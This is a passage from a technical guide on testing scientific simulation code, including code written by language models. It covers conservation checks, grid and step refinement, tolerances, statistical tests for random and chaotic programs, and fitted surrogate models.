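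The second-largest error in E3SM was closer to an ordinary programming fault. Two parts of the model used different formulas to relate evaporation to the heat it carries, and one formula was too simple. A tester who blamed the whole imbalance on the negative values would have missed this error, so it helps to measure how much each reset adds and check whether the rest of the balance closes.

A solver that stops too early can lose mass as well. In a test by Birken and Linders on a very coarse grid, the Gauss–Seidel method lost mass after one iteration in both example problems, and the Jacobi method gained mass in one. The error should shrink as the tester tightens the solver's stopping tolerance. But the lack of a mass error doesn't show that the solver has finished, since GMRES, another common solver, conserved mass perfectly after one iteration while still far from solving the equations.

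### Corrections that force the total to be right

A program can pass any check of a total by rescaling its output after each step:

```python
u *= initial_total / u.sum()
```

If a fault makes dye leak out at one wall, this line puts the missing dye back everywhere else. Correcting one conserved quantity this way can also make another wrong. Suppose a simulation of colliding particles has lost 1% of its kinetic energy. Raising every speed by about 0.5% restores the energy but also raises the total momentum by 0.5%.

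*Conservation of Dry Air, Water, and Energy in CAM* (Harrop, Pritchard and colleagues, 2022) describes a correction that hid an error in CAM6, a widely used model of the atmosphere. When water vapour condenses, the model keeps the energy released by condensation but discards the vapour's other forms of energy. The correction then spreads the global error evenly over all the columns of air, so the planet's total energy is right.

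Suppose rain causes an error of 100 units in one of 100 columns of equal area. The correction subtracts one unit from every column. The rainy column still has an error of 99 units, and each of the others now has an error of −1. In CAM6, the local error in the rainiest regions averaged as much as 40 watts per square metre over a year. Correcting each column separately instead changed the simulated rainfall considerably, especially its variability.

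Such corrections are common, and a small one may remove only truncation error. Zhang and colleagues used some in E3SM, but called them remedies that leave the underlying problems in place. The E3SM team's notes also list an energy correction that compensates for different definitions of energy in the atmosphere and the ocean, which the team aims to remove in the long term.

A tester should search generated code for lines that rescale a result or subtract its average error, then run the program without them. If it can't run without them, the tester can record the size of each correction before the program applies it. The tester can also check the balance of a small region by measuring the flow across its edges. The region should be part of the full simulation, because in a separate run the program would correct that region's total too.

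## Telling approximation error from a fault

A simulation can violate a conservation law because its code is wrong or because its numerical method is crude, and the size of a single violation is often not enough to tell which. Repeating the test with a smaller time step or a finer grid usually distinguishes the two, because the error of a correct program shrinks at a known rate, while most faults leave a violation that refinement doesn't remove.

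### An oscillator that gains energy

Take the mass on a spring again, with the mass and the stiffness both equal to 1. It starts at x = 1 with velocity v = 0, and the program follows it until t = 10. The energy, (x² + v²)/2, should stay at 0.5. The following function solves the problem with the ordinary Euler method, also called explicit Euler, and returns the largest energy error as a fraction of 0.5:

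```python
def energy_error(h, k=1.0, t_end=10.0):
    x, v, worst = 1.0, 0.0, 0.0
    for _ in range(round(t_end / h)):
        x, v = x + h*v, v - h*k*x
        worst = max(worst, abs(x*x + v*v - 1.0))
    return worst
```

Every step multiplies the energy by 1 + h², because

(x + hv)² + (v − hx)² = (1 + h²)(x² + v²).

The energy grows by 10.5% with 1,000 steps of 0.01 and by 1.0% with 10,000 steps of 0.001. The code is correct, and the growth is approximation error from a crude method.

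Now suppose that a language model has set the stiffness k to 1.1. The exact motion of this wrong spring is x = cos ωt and v = −ω sin ωt, with ω² = 1.1. The intended energy is then off by a factor of

x² + v² = 1 + 0.1 sin² ωt,

so the error reaches 10% twice in every full swing, even if the program solves the wrong equation perfectly.

| Step h | Largest error, correct code | Largest error, stiffness 1.1 |
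|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.5% | 20.1% |
| 0.005 | 5.1% | 14.6% |
| 0.0025 | 2.5% | 12.3% |
| 0.001 | 1.0% | 10.9% |
| 0.0001 | 0.1% | 10.1% |

The correct code with a step of 0.01 and the faulty code with a step of 0.001 give almost the same error. A tester with only one run of each could not tell which code was faulty, but the fault is obvious from reading down the columns.

A tester who finds a violation can work through these steps:

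1. Confirm that the relation applies to this problem and these inputs.
2. Estimate how much of the violation could be rounding error.
3. Tighten the stopping tolerance of any solver inside the program until the violation stops changing.
4. Halve the time step or grid spacing at least twice, repeating the test each time.
5. Compare the rate at which the violation shrinks with the method's order of accuracy.

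Refinement comes last because rounding error and unfinished solvers can both spoil the comparison.

### Does the relation apply?

The energy relation applies to the oscillator because the task includes no friction and no outside force. The stiffness in the energy formula must also come from the task description. If the tester copied 1.1 from the code, the energy would be (1.1x² + v²)/2, the energy error would shrink towards zero with the step size, and the test would miss the fault.

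Duque-Torres, Pfahl and colleagues (2023), in *Bug or not Bug?*, tried to automate part of this judgment. They attributed a violation either to a fault in the program or to a relation that doesn't fit the input. Their example was a calculator that adds, subtracts and multiplies whole numbers, which they ran on 100 random pairs of digits. They checked four relations. Swapping the two numbers, adding a constant to both, or subtracting a constant from both should leave the result unchanged. Multiplying both by a constant greater than 1 should increase it.

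The method records which pairs of numbers violate each relation, then searches for rules that link the violations to the inputs. The multiplying relation failed for 1% of the additions and 11% of the multiplications, although the calculator was correct. All these failures involved zeros. Both 0 + 0 and 0 × 7, for instance, are still 0 after the tester doubles both numbers. For subtraction, the search linked the failures to pairs in which the first number was no larger than the second. For example, 2 − 5 is −3, and doubling both numbers lowers the result to −6.

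Violations that cluster at special inputs are a good reason to suspect the relation. But the team also assumed that if a relation failed every time, and a tester had already looked for obvious faults, the relation did not apply to the function. That assumption is risky for new code. The oscillator with the wrong stiffness violates the energy relation from every starting point except rest, so a tester who followed this rule could discard the relation and miss the fault. The rule makes more sense for the team's purpose, which was to build tests that detect later changes to a program.

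The experiment included no planted faults, so it doesn't show how often the method would lead testers to dismiss one. It also used whole-number arithmetic, which has no approximation error, a third possible explanation for a failed test that testers of scientific code have to consider.

### Rounding error and unfinished solvers

Rounding changes the result of each double-precision operation by at most about one part in 10¹⁶. Over 10,000 steps, the oscillator's energy could drift by roughly 2 × 10⁻¹² in the worst case, so rounding can't explain an error of 1%. This kind of estimate fails when later steps amplify earlier errors, as in chaotic systems and calculations that subtract two nearly equal numbers.

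A simple check is to run the test in single and double precision. If the violation hardly changes, rounding is not the cause. Wu and Mitchell's *Mutant Accuracy Testing for Assessing the Implementation of Numerical Algorithms* mentions a more careful tool, the CADNA library, which estimates the rounding error by repeating a calculation several times with different rounding.

Unlike explicit Euler, an implicit method has to solve equations at every step, and each solve leaves a small error. If each of 10,000 steps left an error of 10⁻⁶, the total could reach 0.01. Halving the time step would double the number of steps and could double this error, whereas the tester expects refinement to reduce it. An adaptive solver chooses its own step sizes, so the tester tightens the relative and absolute tolerances instead of halving the time step.

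In *Metamorphic Testing of Programs on Partial Differential Equations*, an early study of the subject, Chen, Feng and Tse (2002) tested a program that calculates the steady temperatures of a square plate from the temperatures of its edges. They planted a fault by changing one variable name in the code that measures how much the temperatures change between iterations. The fault could make the program measure a change of zero too early and stop. On the two coarsest of five grids, the faulty program's results matched those of the correct program, and three kinds of test with equal or symmetrical edge temperatures did not reveal the fault.

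The relation that did reveal the fault compares results from three grids. If every refinement brings the temperature at a point closer to the true value, the result from the coarsest grid cannot lie between the other two. At the centre of the plate, where the true value is 190 degrees (the average of the four edges), the faulty program gave 189.93 on a 15 × 15 grid, 189.95 on a 31 × 31 grid and 188.66 on a 63 × 63 grid. The coarsest grid's result lies between the other two, which violates the relation. The test detected the fault at four of the nine points the team checked, where the errors were between 0.2% and 0.7%.

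Checking the rate of change would have detected more. The method's error is proportional to the square of the spacing, so each halving of the spacing should change the temperature by about a quarter as much as the previous halving did. At one point that satisfied the relation, the successive changes were 1.14, 0.37, 0.07 and then 0.67 degrees. The last change was larger than the one before it at all nine points.

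Tightening the stopping tolerance would have given another clue, because the results would have stayed the same. The program stopped when it measured a change of zero, so a stricter tolerance could not have made it continue.

### The rate at which the error shrinks

A method has order of accuracy p if its truncation error is roughly proportional to hᵖ when h is small. Halving h then divides the error by 2ᵖ, which is 2 for explicit Euler, 4 for a second-order method and 16 for a fourth-order one. If D(h) is the size of the violation at step h, the observed order is

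p = log₂[D(h)/D(h/2)].

Wu and Mitchell describe four levels of testing for numerical code. At the lowest level, an expert judges whether the output looks right. The next three levels test, in order, whether the error is small enough, whether it shrinks with refinement, and whether it shrinks at the theoretical rate. These three normally need an accurate answer to compare with. In a metamorphic test, testers can use the amount by which the outputs violate the metamorphic relation in place of the error, because an exact solution would not violate it at all.

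For the correct oscillator, the observed order is 1.04 between steps of 0.01 and 0.005, and 1.02 after the next halving. It is approaching 1, the order of explicit Euler. For the faulty oscillator, the observed order is 0.46 and then 0.25, and it is approaching zero.

The tester can also estimate the violation that would remain at an infinitely small step:

D₀ ≈ [2ᵖ D(h/2) − D(h)]/(2ᵖ − 1)

where p is the theoretical order. With the figures for steps of 0.005 and 0.0025, this gives −0.1% for the correct code, which is close enough to zero, and 10.0% for the faulty code.

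The observed order rarely matches the theory exactly. Wu and Mitchell cite two textbooks that advise against expecting agreement to more than two or three significant figures, or about two for all but the simplest problems. This advice doesn't settle whether an observed order of 3.89 is good enough for a fourth-order method. A trend over several refinements is easier to interpret than a single value. If the order rises toward 4, for example from 3.7 to 3.89 to 3.95, the code is probably behaving as it should, but if it falls away from 4, something else is adding to the error.

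A violation can also shrink faster than the theory predicts, because the errors of the two runs partly cancel. This is harmless. For example, when the tester turns the rod around, the errors of most methods cancel, leaving only rounding error.

A refinement study should track the violation as well as the output. The faulty oscillator's position at t = 10 converges to −0.486, although the correct position is −0.839. The differences between successive runs halve each time, as they do for the correct code, so a test that checked only whether the output converges would pass both programs.

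When a program has both a grid and a time step, the tester needs to refine both. Suppose a method for heat conduction is second-order in space and first-order in time. If the tester halves the grid spacing and divides the time step by four, the total error should fall to about a quarter. If the tester refines only the time step, the error from the grid stays the same and can look like a fault.

### Setting a tolerance

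Refining every test several times can take too long, especially for large simulations. After measuring the approximation error, the tester can set a tolerance based on it and use a single pair of runs for each later test.

The truncation part of the tolerance comes from two step sizes:

truncation estimate = |D(2h) − D(h)|/(2ᵖ − 1).

The tester adds the estimated solver and rounding errors, then multiplies the total by a safety factor. In fluid dynamics, the factor is commonly 3 if there are only two grids and 1.25 if three or more grids confirm the expected order.

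The correct oscillator has an energy error of 2.0% at a step of 0.002 and 1.0% at 0.001. The difference, 1.0%, is the truncation estimate, and the tolerance at a step of 0.001 is 3%. The faulty oscillator has errors of 11.8% and 10.9%, which give an estimate of 0.9% and a tolerance of about 2.8%, so it fails by a wide margin. The method works on faulty code because subtracting one error from the other cancels the part that doesn't depend on the step.

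A smaller mistake could pass the test. If the stiffness were 1.01, the error at a step of 0.001 would be 1.8%, which is within the tolerance. With a step of 0.0001, the tolerance falls to about 0.3% but the error only falls to 1.1%, so the test detects the fault.

The tester should write down the tolerance and the estimates behind it before looking at the result. Raising the tolerance to 12% after seeing a violation of 10.9% would teach the tester nothing, because any program passes when the tolerance is set just above its own violation. If the test fails, the only good reason to loosen the tolerance is evidence that one of the estimates was too low, such as a further refinement in which the violation shrinks at the expected rate.

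The tolerance should also be relative to a sensible scale, such as the oscillator's amplitude. A tolerance relative to the oscillator's position would fail when the position passes through zero, where even a tiny error is infinitely large as a percentage of the correct value. Programs with random output need a statistical limit instead. For some problems, no fixed threshold can accept all correct code and still detect faults.

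Studies with mutants have measured how much the tolerance matters. In *Using Code Mutation to Study Code Faults in Scientific Software*, Hook (2009) used eight small numerical routines, four classes of deliberate change and 1,155 tests. MATmute, the software for the experiments, ran each mutant and measured how far its output differed from the original program's. Hook concluded that tests are of questionable value if the uncertainty in the expected output exceeds about 80% of that output. *Mutation Sensitivity Testing* (Hook and Kelly, 2009), an article on the same experiments, reports that reducing the tolerance often works better than running more tests.

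Kelly, Gray and Shao (2011), in *Examining random and designed tests to detect code mistakes in scientific software*, confirmed the effect of tolerance in another series of small MATLAB functions by measuring the share of detectable mutants that a set of tests caught at each tolerance. These studies treated the original program as correct, so they show how well tests detect a change to working code. A tester of newly generated code has no such original and relies more on the error estimates.

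Testing smaller pieces of a program allows tighter tolerances. Kanewala and Bieman cite work on climate models in which testing an algorithm's small steps separately reduced the build-up of rounding and truncation error. For the oscillator, a tester can work out one step by hand. With h = 0.001, the velocity should change from 0 to −0.001, but the faulty code changes it to −0.0011. The difference is 10%, while the truncation error in that step is less than one part in a million.

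### When refinement misleads

The theoretical order applies only when the step size is small enough. With steps of 1 and 0.5, explicit Euler multiplies the oscillator's energy by 1,024 and 87, which gives an observed order of 3.6 for a first-order method. With steps of 0.25 and 0.125, the observed order is still about 2. The tester should keep reducing the step size until the observed order settles, and discard the coarser runs.

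Truncation error falls as the step shrinks, but rounding error tends to grow because there are more steps. For the oscillator in single precision, the worst-case rounding error overtakes the truncation error at a step of about 0.0003. Below that, the violation of the metamorphic relation may level off or rise even when the code is correct. Double precision moves this crossover to a step of about 10⁻⁸.

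Pressure and density jump across a shock wave, and a grid method spreads the jump over a few cells. Refining the grid narrows those cells, but the largest error inside them stays about the same. The average error over the whole region typically falls only in proportion to the cell width h, even if the method is second-order for smooth flows. The tester should therefore measure the order of convergence on a smooth flow first, then expect no better than first order when there is a shock.

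A result can also have a small average error but the wrong shape. *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (Yang, 2026) describes a system that automatically checks generated simulations for stability, convergence and estimated error. In 3 of 10 cases that Yang designed to defeat these checks, the result met the limit on average error but had features such as false ripples or the wrong shock structure.

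Across 134 cases, 50 of them deliberately difficult, checks before the simulation ran reduced the share of silent failures from 42% to 6%. Further checks on the output, including conservation and symmetry, reduced it to 1.5%. Yang's company is developing the system, so independent replication would be valuable. But the results suggest that convergence checks and checks of physical relations detect different failures.

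Many flow programs use slope limiters, which reduce the variation within a cell to prevent false ripples near a jump. Common limiters also flatten real peaks, so a second-order method becomes first-order there. The largest error is often at a peak, so it shrinks more slowly than the average error as the grid is refined. If the program can run without the limiter, it should reach its full order on a smooth problem.

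In an L-shaped plate with its edges at a fixed temperature, the temperature near the inward-pointing corner generally varies as r^(2/3), where r is the distance from the corner, so its slope is infinite at the corner. On a uniform grid, this reduces a second-order method to an order of about 4/3 over the rest of the plate, and halving the spacing divides the error by about 2.5 instead of 4. A tester can run the same code on a square plate with smoothly varying edge temperatures to see whether the full order returns.

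Some faults cause an error that disappears with refinement, but at the wrong rate. The leapfrog method updates the velocity by half a step, the position by a whole step, and the velocity by another half step. Suppose the code instead makes the whole velocity update at the beginning. For the oscillator, the largest energy errors are as follows.

| Step h | Correct leapfrog | Whole velocity step |
|---|---|---|
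| 0.01 | 0.0025% | 0.50% |
| 0.005 | 0.0006% | 0.25% |

Both programs conserve energy well and improve with refinement, so both would pass a tolerance of 1%. A tolerance calculated from the faulty program's own runs at step sizes of 0.02 and 0.01 would be about 0.5%, as large as the violation itself. The fault shows only in the order of convergence, because halving the step should divide the error by 4 but divides it by 2 in the faulty program.

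Even checking the order of convergence can't reveal a fault whose error shrinks at the correct rate. Wu and Mitchell added an error proportional to h⁴ to a fourth-order integration routine and noted that an order check would not catch it. They thought it debatable whether the result was faulty, since the added error was about the size of the truncation error.

One proposed test is to make many small changes to a program and see whether its accuracy suffers. High-order methods rely on coefficients chosen to cancel the larger errors, so almost any change to a correct program should make it less accurate. When the original code was correct, between 5% and 9% of the changed versions (mutants) of an integration routine were about as accurate as the original or better, compared with fewer than 1% for a curve-fitting routine. But some faulty programs were just as sensitive to changes as the correct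 ones, so the test could not reliably tell them apart.

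## Random, chaotic and data-fitted models

Refining the grid or time step can show whether a violated relation comes from a bug only if a correct program computes one definite answer that obeys the relation. A simulation that uses random numbers gives a different output each time. In a chaotic simulation, rounding error grows until two correct runs look completely different. A program that contains a formula or neural network fitted to data can do exactly what its author intended and still break a physical law, because the fitted part doesn't obey that law.

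### Comparing random outputs

A Monte Carlo program estimates a quantity by simulating many random cases. For example, it might estimate the fraction of neutrons that pass through a shield by following each neutron through a random series of collisions. If the tester doubles both the shield's thickness and the average distances between collisions, the fraction should stay the same, because only the scale has changed. But two runs with different random numbers will rarely count exactly the same number of neutrons getting through.

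Ralph Guderlei and Johannes Mayer proposed statistical metamorphic testing in 2007. It compares the distributions of the outputs and uses a hypothesis test to decide whether chance could explain the difference.

Say each run follows n = 10,000 neutrons, and 2,000 get through in the source run and 2,090 in the follow-up run. The fractions are p₁ = 0.200 and p₂ = 0.209. The standard error of their difference, which is the typical size of a difference due to chance, is

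SE = √{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n} ≈ 0.0057.

The observed difference of 0.009 is 1.6 standard errors. A test at the 5% level fails if the difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens about 5% of the time with correct code, so this pair of runs passes.

```python
def same_fraction(hits1, hits2, n, limit=1.96):
    p1, p2 = hits1 / n, hits2 / n
    se = ((p1*(1 - p1) + p2*(1 - p2)) / n) ** 0.5
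    return abs(p1 - p2) <= limit * se
```

To compare averages, such as the mean neutron energy, the tester replaces p₁(1 − p₁) and p₂(1 − p₂) with the variances of the two samples. *Testing Randomized Software by Means of Statistical Hypothesis Tests* (Guderlei, Mayer and colleagues, 2007) recommends more than 30 outputs per sample for this kind of test.

A small sample can easily miss a fault. If a fault lowers the follow-up fraction from 20% to 19%, the test above detects it only about 43% of the time. To detect it 90% of the time, each run needs

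n ≈ (1.96 + 1.28)² [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

or about 33,000 neutrons. Very large samples have the opposite problem, because they can detect the truncation error of correct code. The limit should then be the ordinary tolerance plus 1.96 standard errors.

Some faults change the spread of the outputs but not their average. Guderlei and colleagues made 1,280 mutants of a function that turns evenly distributed random numbers into normally distributed ones. With samples of 500, checking the mean detected 107 mutants and checking the variance detected 148. Together they detected 194, nearly as many as the 208 that a direct comparison with the original program detected.

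The results were worse for a program that draws random mosaics. The team reduced each mosaic to four numbers, such as the number of cells per unit area, and detected at most 66 mutants. It detected 139 when it gave each mutant the same random numbers as the original program and compared their outputs directly. The four numbers probably left out much of the information, so someone testing a program with complex output should compare as many features as practical.

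To make wrong verdicts rare, the team ran every test 501 times and took the majority result, which required about 250,000 runs of the program. A single test on all the outputs together would use those runs more efficiently.

Statistical relations can also outperform ordinary tests. Rounds and Kanewala (2018), in *Systematic Testing of Genetic Algorithms*, found 17 relations for a genetic algorithm, a program that searches for good solutions by random variation and selection. These relations detected more mutants than unit tests based on known outputs did.

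### Testing many relations at once

If the code is correct, a tester who checks 20 independent relations at the 5% level will get 20 × 0.05 = 1 false alarm on average. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each relation then has a 0.25% chance of a false alarm, and the limit rises from 1.96 to 3.02 standard errors. The chance of at least one false alarm is at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. With the higher limit, detecting the one-point fault in the shield program 90% of the time takes about 58,000 neutrons per run instead of 33,000.

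Holm's method gives the same protection and detects slightly more violations. For each relation, the tester calculates a p-value, the probability that correct code would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. The smallest p-value must be below 0.05/20 to count as a violation, the next below 0.05/19, and so on. The tester stops at the first p-value that is not below its limit.

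The tester should choose the sample size and the number of attempts in advance. *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (2021) warns that rerunning tests that fail at random can mask real bugs. If the shield test has a 43% chance of detecting a fault and the tester accepts a pass on any of three attempts, the faulty program passes 92% of the time. A fairer approach is to repeat a failed test once with new random numbers and a much larger sample, and accept the second result whatever it is.

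### Sharing random seeds

Programs usually generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Using one seed for both runs can remove the noise from a test. In the shield example, every neutron in the follow-up run then takes the same path as in the source run, but twice as large. Doubling a number doesn't affect its rounding, so the two counts should match exactly, and even one extra neutron reveals a fault.

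Sharing seeds also helps when the outputs should differ slightly. If the tester makes the shield 1% thicker, most neutrons end the same way in both runs, so a small drop in the fraction is easier to detect. This works best if each neutron has its own seed. Otherwise, an extra collision in one run changes the random numbers that every later neutron gets. The tester should also calculate the standard error from the neutron-by-neutron differences, because the formula above assumes independent runs and would overestimate the noise.

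A shared seed can hide faults in how the program uses random numbers. Suppose the program splits its 10,000 neutrons into 100 batches and resets the seed at the start of each batch. It then simulates the same 100 neutrons 100 times. Two runs with the same seed agree perfectly, even though the standard error of each fraction is 0.04 instead of 0.004.

To catch this, the tester can run the source input with 20 different seeds and compare the spread of the results with the theoretical standard error. A spread ten times too large points to repeated random numbers. If the results don't vary at all, the program is probably ignoring the tester's seed. *Test Flakiness' Causes, Detection, Impact and Responses* (2022) notes that a program may use several libraries with separate seeds, so setting only one seed leaves some randomness uncontrolled.

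### Chaotic programs

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. A standard example is the Lorenz system, a highly simplified model of air rising and sinking as it is heated from below:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The difference between two nearby runs grows on average in proportion to exp(λt), where λ is about 0.906. If rounding makes the runs differ by 10⁻¹⁶ at the start, the difference reaches 10⁻² at

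t = ln(10⁻²/10⁻¹⁶)/λ ≈ 32/λ,

which is about 36 time units. Soon afterwards the two runs are no more alike than two runs with unrelated starting points. Higher precision doesn't help much, because each extra decimal digit delays this by only about 2.5 time units.

The simplest solution is to compare the runs early. After 10 time units, the rounding difference is typically about 10⁻¹², well below a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, while a coefficient that is wrong in the third digit would produce a far larger difference. If the follow-up run uses a different time step, the comparison has to come sooner, because a truncation error of 10⁻⁶ grows to 10⁻² in about 10 time units.

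For most programs the tester doesn't know λ, and the growth rate varies along the path anyway. In practice, the tester can find the limit by repeating the source run with a tiny change to one starting value and noting when the two runs differ by more than the tolerance. The test should compare the source and follow-up runs well before that point.

Chaos doesn't affect the comparison between two runs if both round in exactly the same way. For example, reversing the signs of x and y at the start of the Lorenz simulation should reverse them in every later step, to the last digit, because changing a sign doesn't affect rounding. Rescaling by powers of 2 works for the same reason. *Property Testing for Ocean Models* mentions another common check, in which the model saves its full state halfway through, restarts, and has to match an uninterrupted run exactly.

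A tester can also run the same code on a problem that isn't chaotic. Changing the 28 in the Lorenz equations to 10 makes the system settle into a steady state, and rounding differences die away. For ocean models, *Property Testing for Ocean Models* suggests starting with a current whose pressure exactly balances the effect of the Earth's rotation and checking that the model maintains that current. One of its metamorphic relations concerns Rossby waves, which are large, slow waves that exist because the effect of rotation varies with latitude. Doubling the rate of that variation should double the speed of the waves. These are proposals, and nobody knows yet which would find the most faults.

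### Averages over long runs

Short runs can miss faults that build up slowly, such as a small leak of heat. To look for these faults, the tester can compare long-run statistics. Two simulations of the Lorenz system from different starting points soon give different values of z at any given moment, but over a long run z averages about 23.5 in both.

Successive values within a run are similar, so they carry less information than independent ones. If neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.9 that fades steadily with distance, 10,000 of them are worth about 530 independent values. A tester who ignored this would underestimate the standard error more than fourfold and get many false alarms. To correct for it, the tester can discard the start of the run, divide the rest into perhaps 50 long blocks, and treat the block averages as the sample. Random programs in which each state depends on the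 previous one, such as many simulations of magnets, need the same treatment.

Some long-run averages must also satisfy an exact rule, which can be checked with a single run. In the Lorenz system, z stays between about 0 and 50, so over 1,000 time units its average rate of change is at most 0.05. The third equation therefore requires the average of xy to be within 0.05 of 8/3 times the average of z, apart from truncation error. In Fortran, `8/3` is integer division and gives 2. A program with that mistake would still run, but its average of xy would be 25% too low for its average of z.

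According to *Specification and Verification for Climate Modeling* (2025), a climate model often cannot reproduce identical digits after a change of hardware or software, so developers test whether the whole model's new results are statistically distinguishable from the old ones.

*HECT* (2020) describes how this works for the Community Earth System Model. The developers run a trusted version many times, changing the initial temperatures by about 10⁻¹⁴ each time, to see how much the results vary naturally. They then reduce the global averages of the model's variables to 50 numbers and check whether runs of the modified version fall within the range of the trusted runs. *HECT* notes that this reduction makes the test somewhat less sensitive, and that the method has no theoretical guarantee on its error rates. A later version of the test, described in *Nine time steps*, compares results after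 only nine steps of the atmosphere model, so the runs can be very short.

Newly generated code has no trusted version, but a tester can adapt the idea by making two sets of slightly altered runs, one from the source input and one from the follow-up input. The tester then transforms the second set of outputs back and checks whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

### When the fitted model breaks the relation

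Scientific programs often contain formulas that someone has fitted to measurements. For example, the maximum pressure of water vapour in air is 0.61 kilopascals at 0 °C, 2.34 at 20 °C and 7.38 at 40 °C. The quadratic curve through these points is

p = 0.61 + 0.00375T + 0.0041375T²

where T is the temperature in degrees Celsius. The pressure should always rise with temperature, and between 0 and 40 °C the formula obeys that rule. Below about −0.5 °C, however, it gives higher pressures for colder air. At −20 °C it gives 2.2 kilopascals, about twenty times the true value. A program that uses this formula in a cold climate will fail a direction test even if every line correctly implements it. The violation is worth knowing about, but correcting it requires a better formula.

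The same problem is more common with surrogates, which are neural networks trained to imitate a slower simulation. A surrogate learns from examples and may never learn the physical laws behind them. In June 2026, Li and colleagues published a procedure for deciding which relations are fair tests of such a network. They accept a relation only if

- it has a basis in physics or in the design of the software
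- the inputs meet its preconditions
- the boundaries and the comparison of outputs still make sense after the transformation
- the tolerance is larger than the numerical error of the measurement itself.

If a relation fails one of these conditions, the tester rejects it, postpones it until there is more evidence, or uses it only as a stress test, in which a violation doesn't count as a fault.

The team applied the procedure mainly to the cylinder-flow networks from their mass checks, but also to networks for flow past a wing, heat conduction and Burgers' equation (a simple model of fluid motion). The table gives some of the results.

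| Relation | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Renumbering the mesh points in the cylinder flow | Accepted | Exact agreement |
| Reflecting the cylinder flow on its usual mesh | Stress test only, because the cylinder is off centre | 180 violations in 180 comparisons |
| Reflecting a flow on a perfectly symmetrical mesh | Accepted | 18 violations in 18 comparisons |
| Shifting heat or Burgers' flow in a region whose opposite edges join | Accepted | 24 passes in 24 comparisons |
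| Conserving the total in the same region | Accepted | 24 violations in 24 comparisons |

The networks' design makes them pass the renumbering test whatever they have learned, so a violation would point to a coding error. The same is probably true of the shifting test. But the networks have to learn reflection and conservation from data, so a violation of those relations suggests that they have learned them imperfectly.

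Ordinary accuracy checks would not have revealed this. One cylinder network's predictions for the next time step were typically within about 2% of the reference data, but its outputs for the original and reflected flows differed by 74%. Part of that difference came from the asymmetrical mesh. On the symmetrical mesh, the difference was 110%, but that mesh had no cylinder and was unlike the training data, so the figure shows only that the network lacks exact symmetry.

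The 180 comparisons are not independent either, because they come from six trained versions of one kind of network, each tested at ten successive moments in three flows. Two other designs gave the same pattern, which makes it less likely that a single implementation caused it. The study is weaker as a test of fault detection. Adding the symmetry tests to the mass check raised the number of planted faults detected only from three to five out of ten, and all five detected faults were severe.

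Li and colleagues also asked three language models to propose relations without showing them the four conditions. Of the 25 proposals, a panel of other models accepted 4, kept 2 as stress tests, postponed 6 and rejected 13.

### When experts are unsure of the relation

For some natural systems, even experts don't know exactly how the output should respond to a change in input. In *Metamorphic testing of machine learning and conceptual hydrologic models*, Reichert, Ma and colleagues (2024) studied this problem with models that predict river flow from rainfall and temperature. They compared two conceptual models, which use simplified equations for snow, soil and groundwater, with a neural network trained on 671 river basins in the United States. They tested all three on 12 basins where each model had closely matched past measurements.

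One follow-up run increased all rainfall by 10%, and another raised all temperatures by 1 °C. More rain should increase the flow, apart from brief dips when a flood arrives and passes earlier. Warming should reduce the flow in low, warm basins, because more water evaporates. In high, snowy basins, warming should increase the flow early in the melting season and reduce it later, when the snow has run out.

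All the models responded to extra rain in the expected direction. But in the low basins, the neural network often predicted that warming would increase the flow, especially during floods. The experts could have been wrong, because the network was trained on basins in many climates and might have captured an effect of warmer conditions that they had overlooked.

To find out, the team retrained the network on different sets of basins. When it was trained only on the 211 basins with an average elevation below 300 metres, its response to warming reversed and mostly matched expectations. All versions fitted past measurements very well. Because the direction of the response depended on the training data, the original prediction was unreliable, whether or not the experts' expectations were right. The reversal also suggests that the training data, rather than a coding error, caused the unexpected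 response.

Expectations were less clear for basins at intermediate altitudes, where the effects of snow and evaporation overlap. There and in the high basins, the models' responses followed the same general pattern but often differed in size, and the test could not show which was right. Even the rainfall relation has limits. Past records show that river flow fell in some regions where rainfall rose, though temperatures had risen there too. A larger change in rainfall could also alter the vegetation and soil.

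Testers should separate relations that follow from the equations from those that rest on expert judgment. A violation of an uncertain relation is a reason to investigate, and comparing several models or training sets can show where to look.

### Testing the code around a fitted model

The best way to find coding errors in a program that contains a fitted model is to replace the model temporarily with a simple function that obeys the relation being tested, even if the function is inaccurate. For instance, a tester could replace the quadratic fit for vapour pressure with 0.61 exp(0.06T), which always rises with temperature. If a weather program still predicts less evaporation from a warmer lake in otherwise identical conditions, the fault is in the surrounding code. If the violation disappears, the tester should examine the original formula and the inputs it receives.

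The replacement can hide a mismatch between the program and the real model. For example, a program might supply temperatures in kelvin to a formula that expects degrees Celsius, and it would still pass the direction test if the replacement's output also rises with temperature. The tester should record the values that reach the real model and check their units, order and whether they fall within the range of the data used to fit it.

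The fitted model usually has reference outputs, even when the whole program doesn't. A fitted formula should reproduce the values published with it, and a neural network should give the same predictions in the new program as in the one that trained it, apart from rounding error. Most networks also rescale their inputs and outputs, so testers can also check that rescaling data and then reversing the rescaling returns the original values.

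The code that trains a network can contain faults too. A tester can train the network on artificial data that follows a known rule, such as river flow always being half the rainfall, and check that doubling the rainfall doubles the predicted flow. Training usually starts from random values, so the tester should train several networks and compare their average response with the rule. *Testing convolutional neural network based deep learning systems* applies statistical metamorphic testing to networks in this way, without fixing the random seed.

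## Faults that the relations miss

A program can satisfy every relation in a set of tests and still be wrong. Suppose a language model writes the rod simulation correctly, except that it doubles the conductivity. The program passes tests of all seven kinds described earlier. For example, an insulated rod still keeps its heat, and reversing the input still reverses the output. The program even passes the direction test that requires the middle of the rod to be at least one degree warmer after a hotter start, although the increase is 1.8 degrees when it should be 4.7.

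These relations all follow from the form of the heat equation. Doubling the conductivity leaves that form unchanged, so the program correctly simulates a rod made of a different material. The pendulum code without 2π and the dye that moved at twice the correct speed also passed their tests because their faults preserve the property that each test checks. The same is true of the faults that Li and colleagues predicted scaling tests would miss.

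### Measuring the gap with mutants

Testers can estimate how much a set of relations misses by planting faults in a program they believe to be correct. They make mutants of the program and count how many violate at least one relation. They leave out equivalent mutants, which compute the same thing as the original and so contain no fault.

For example, a simple rod simulation might calculate each new temperature like this:

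```python
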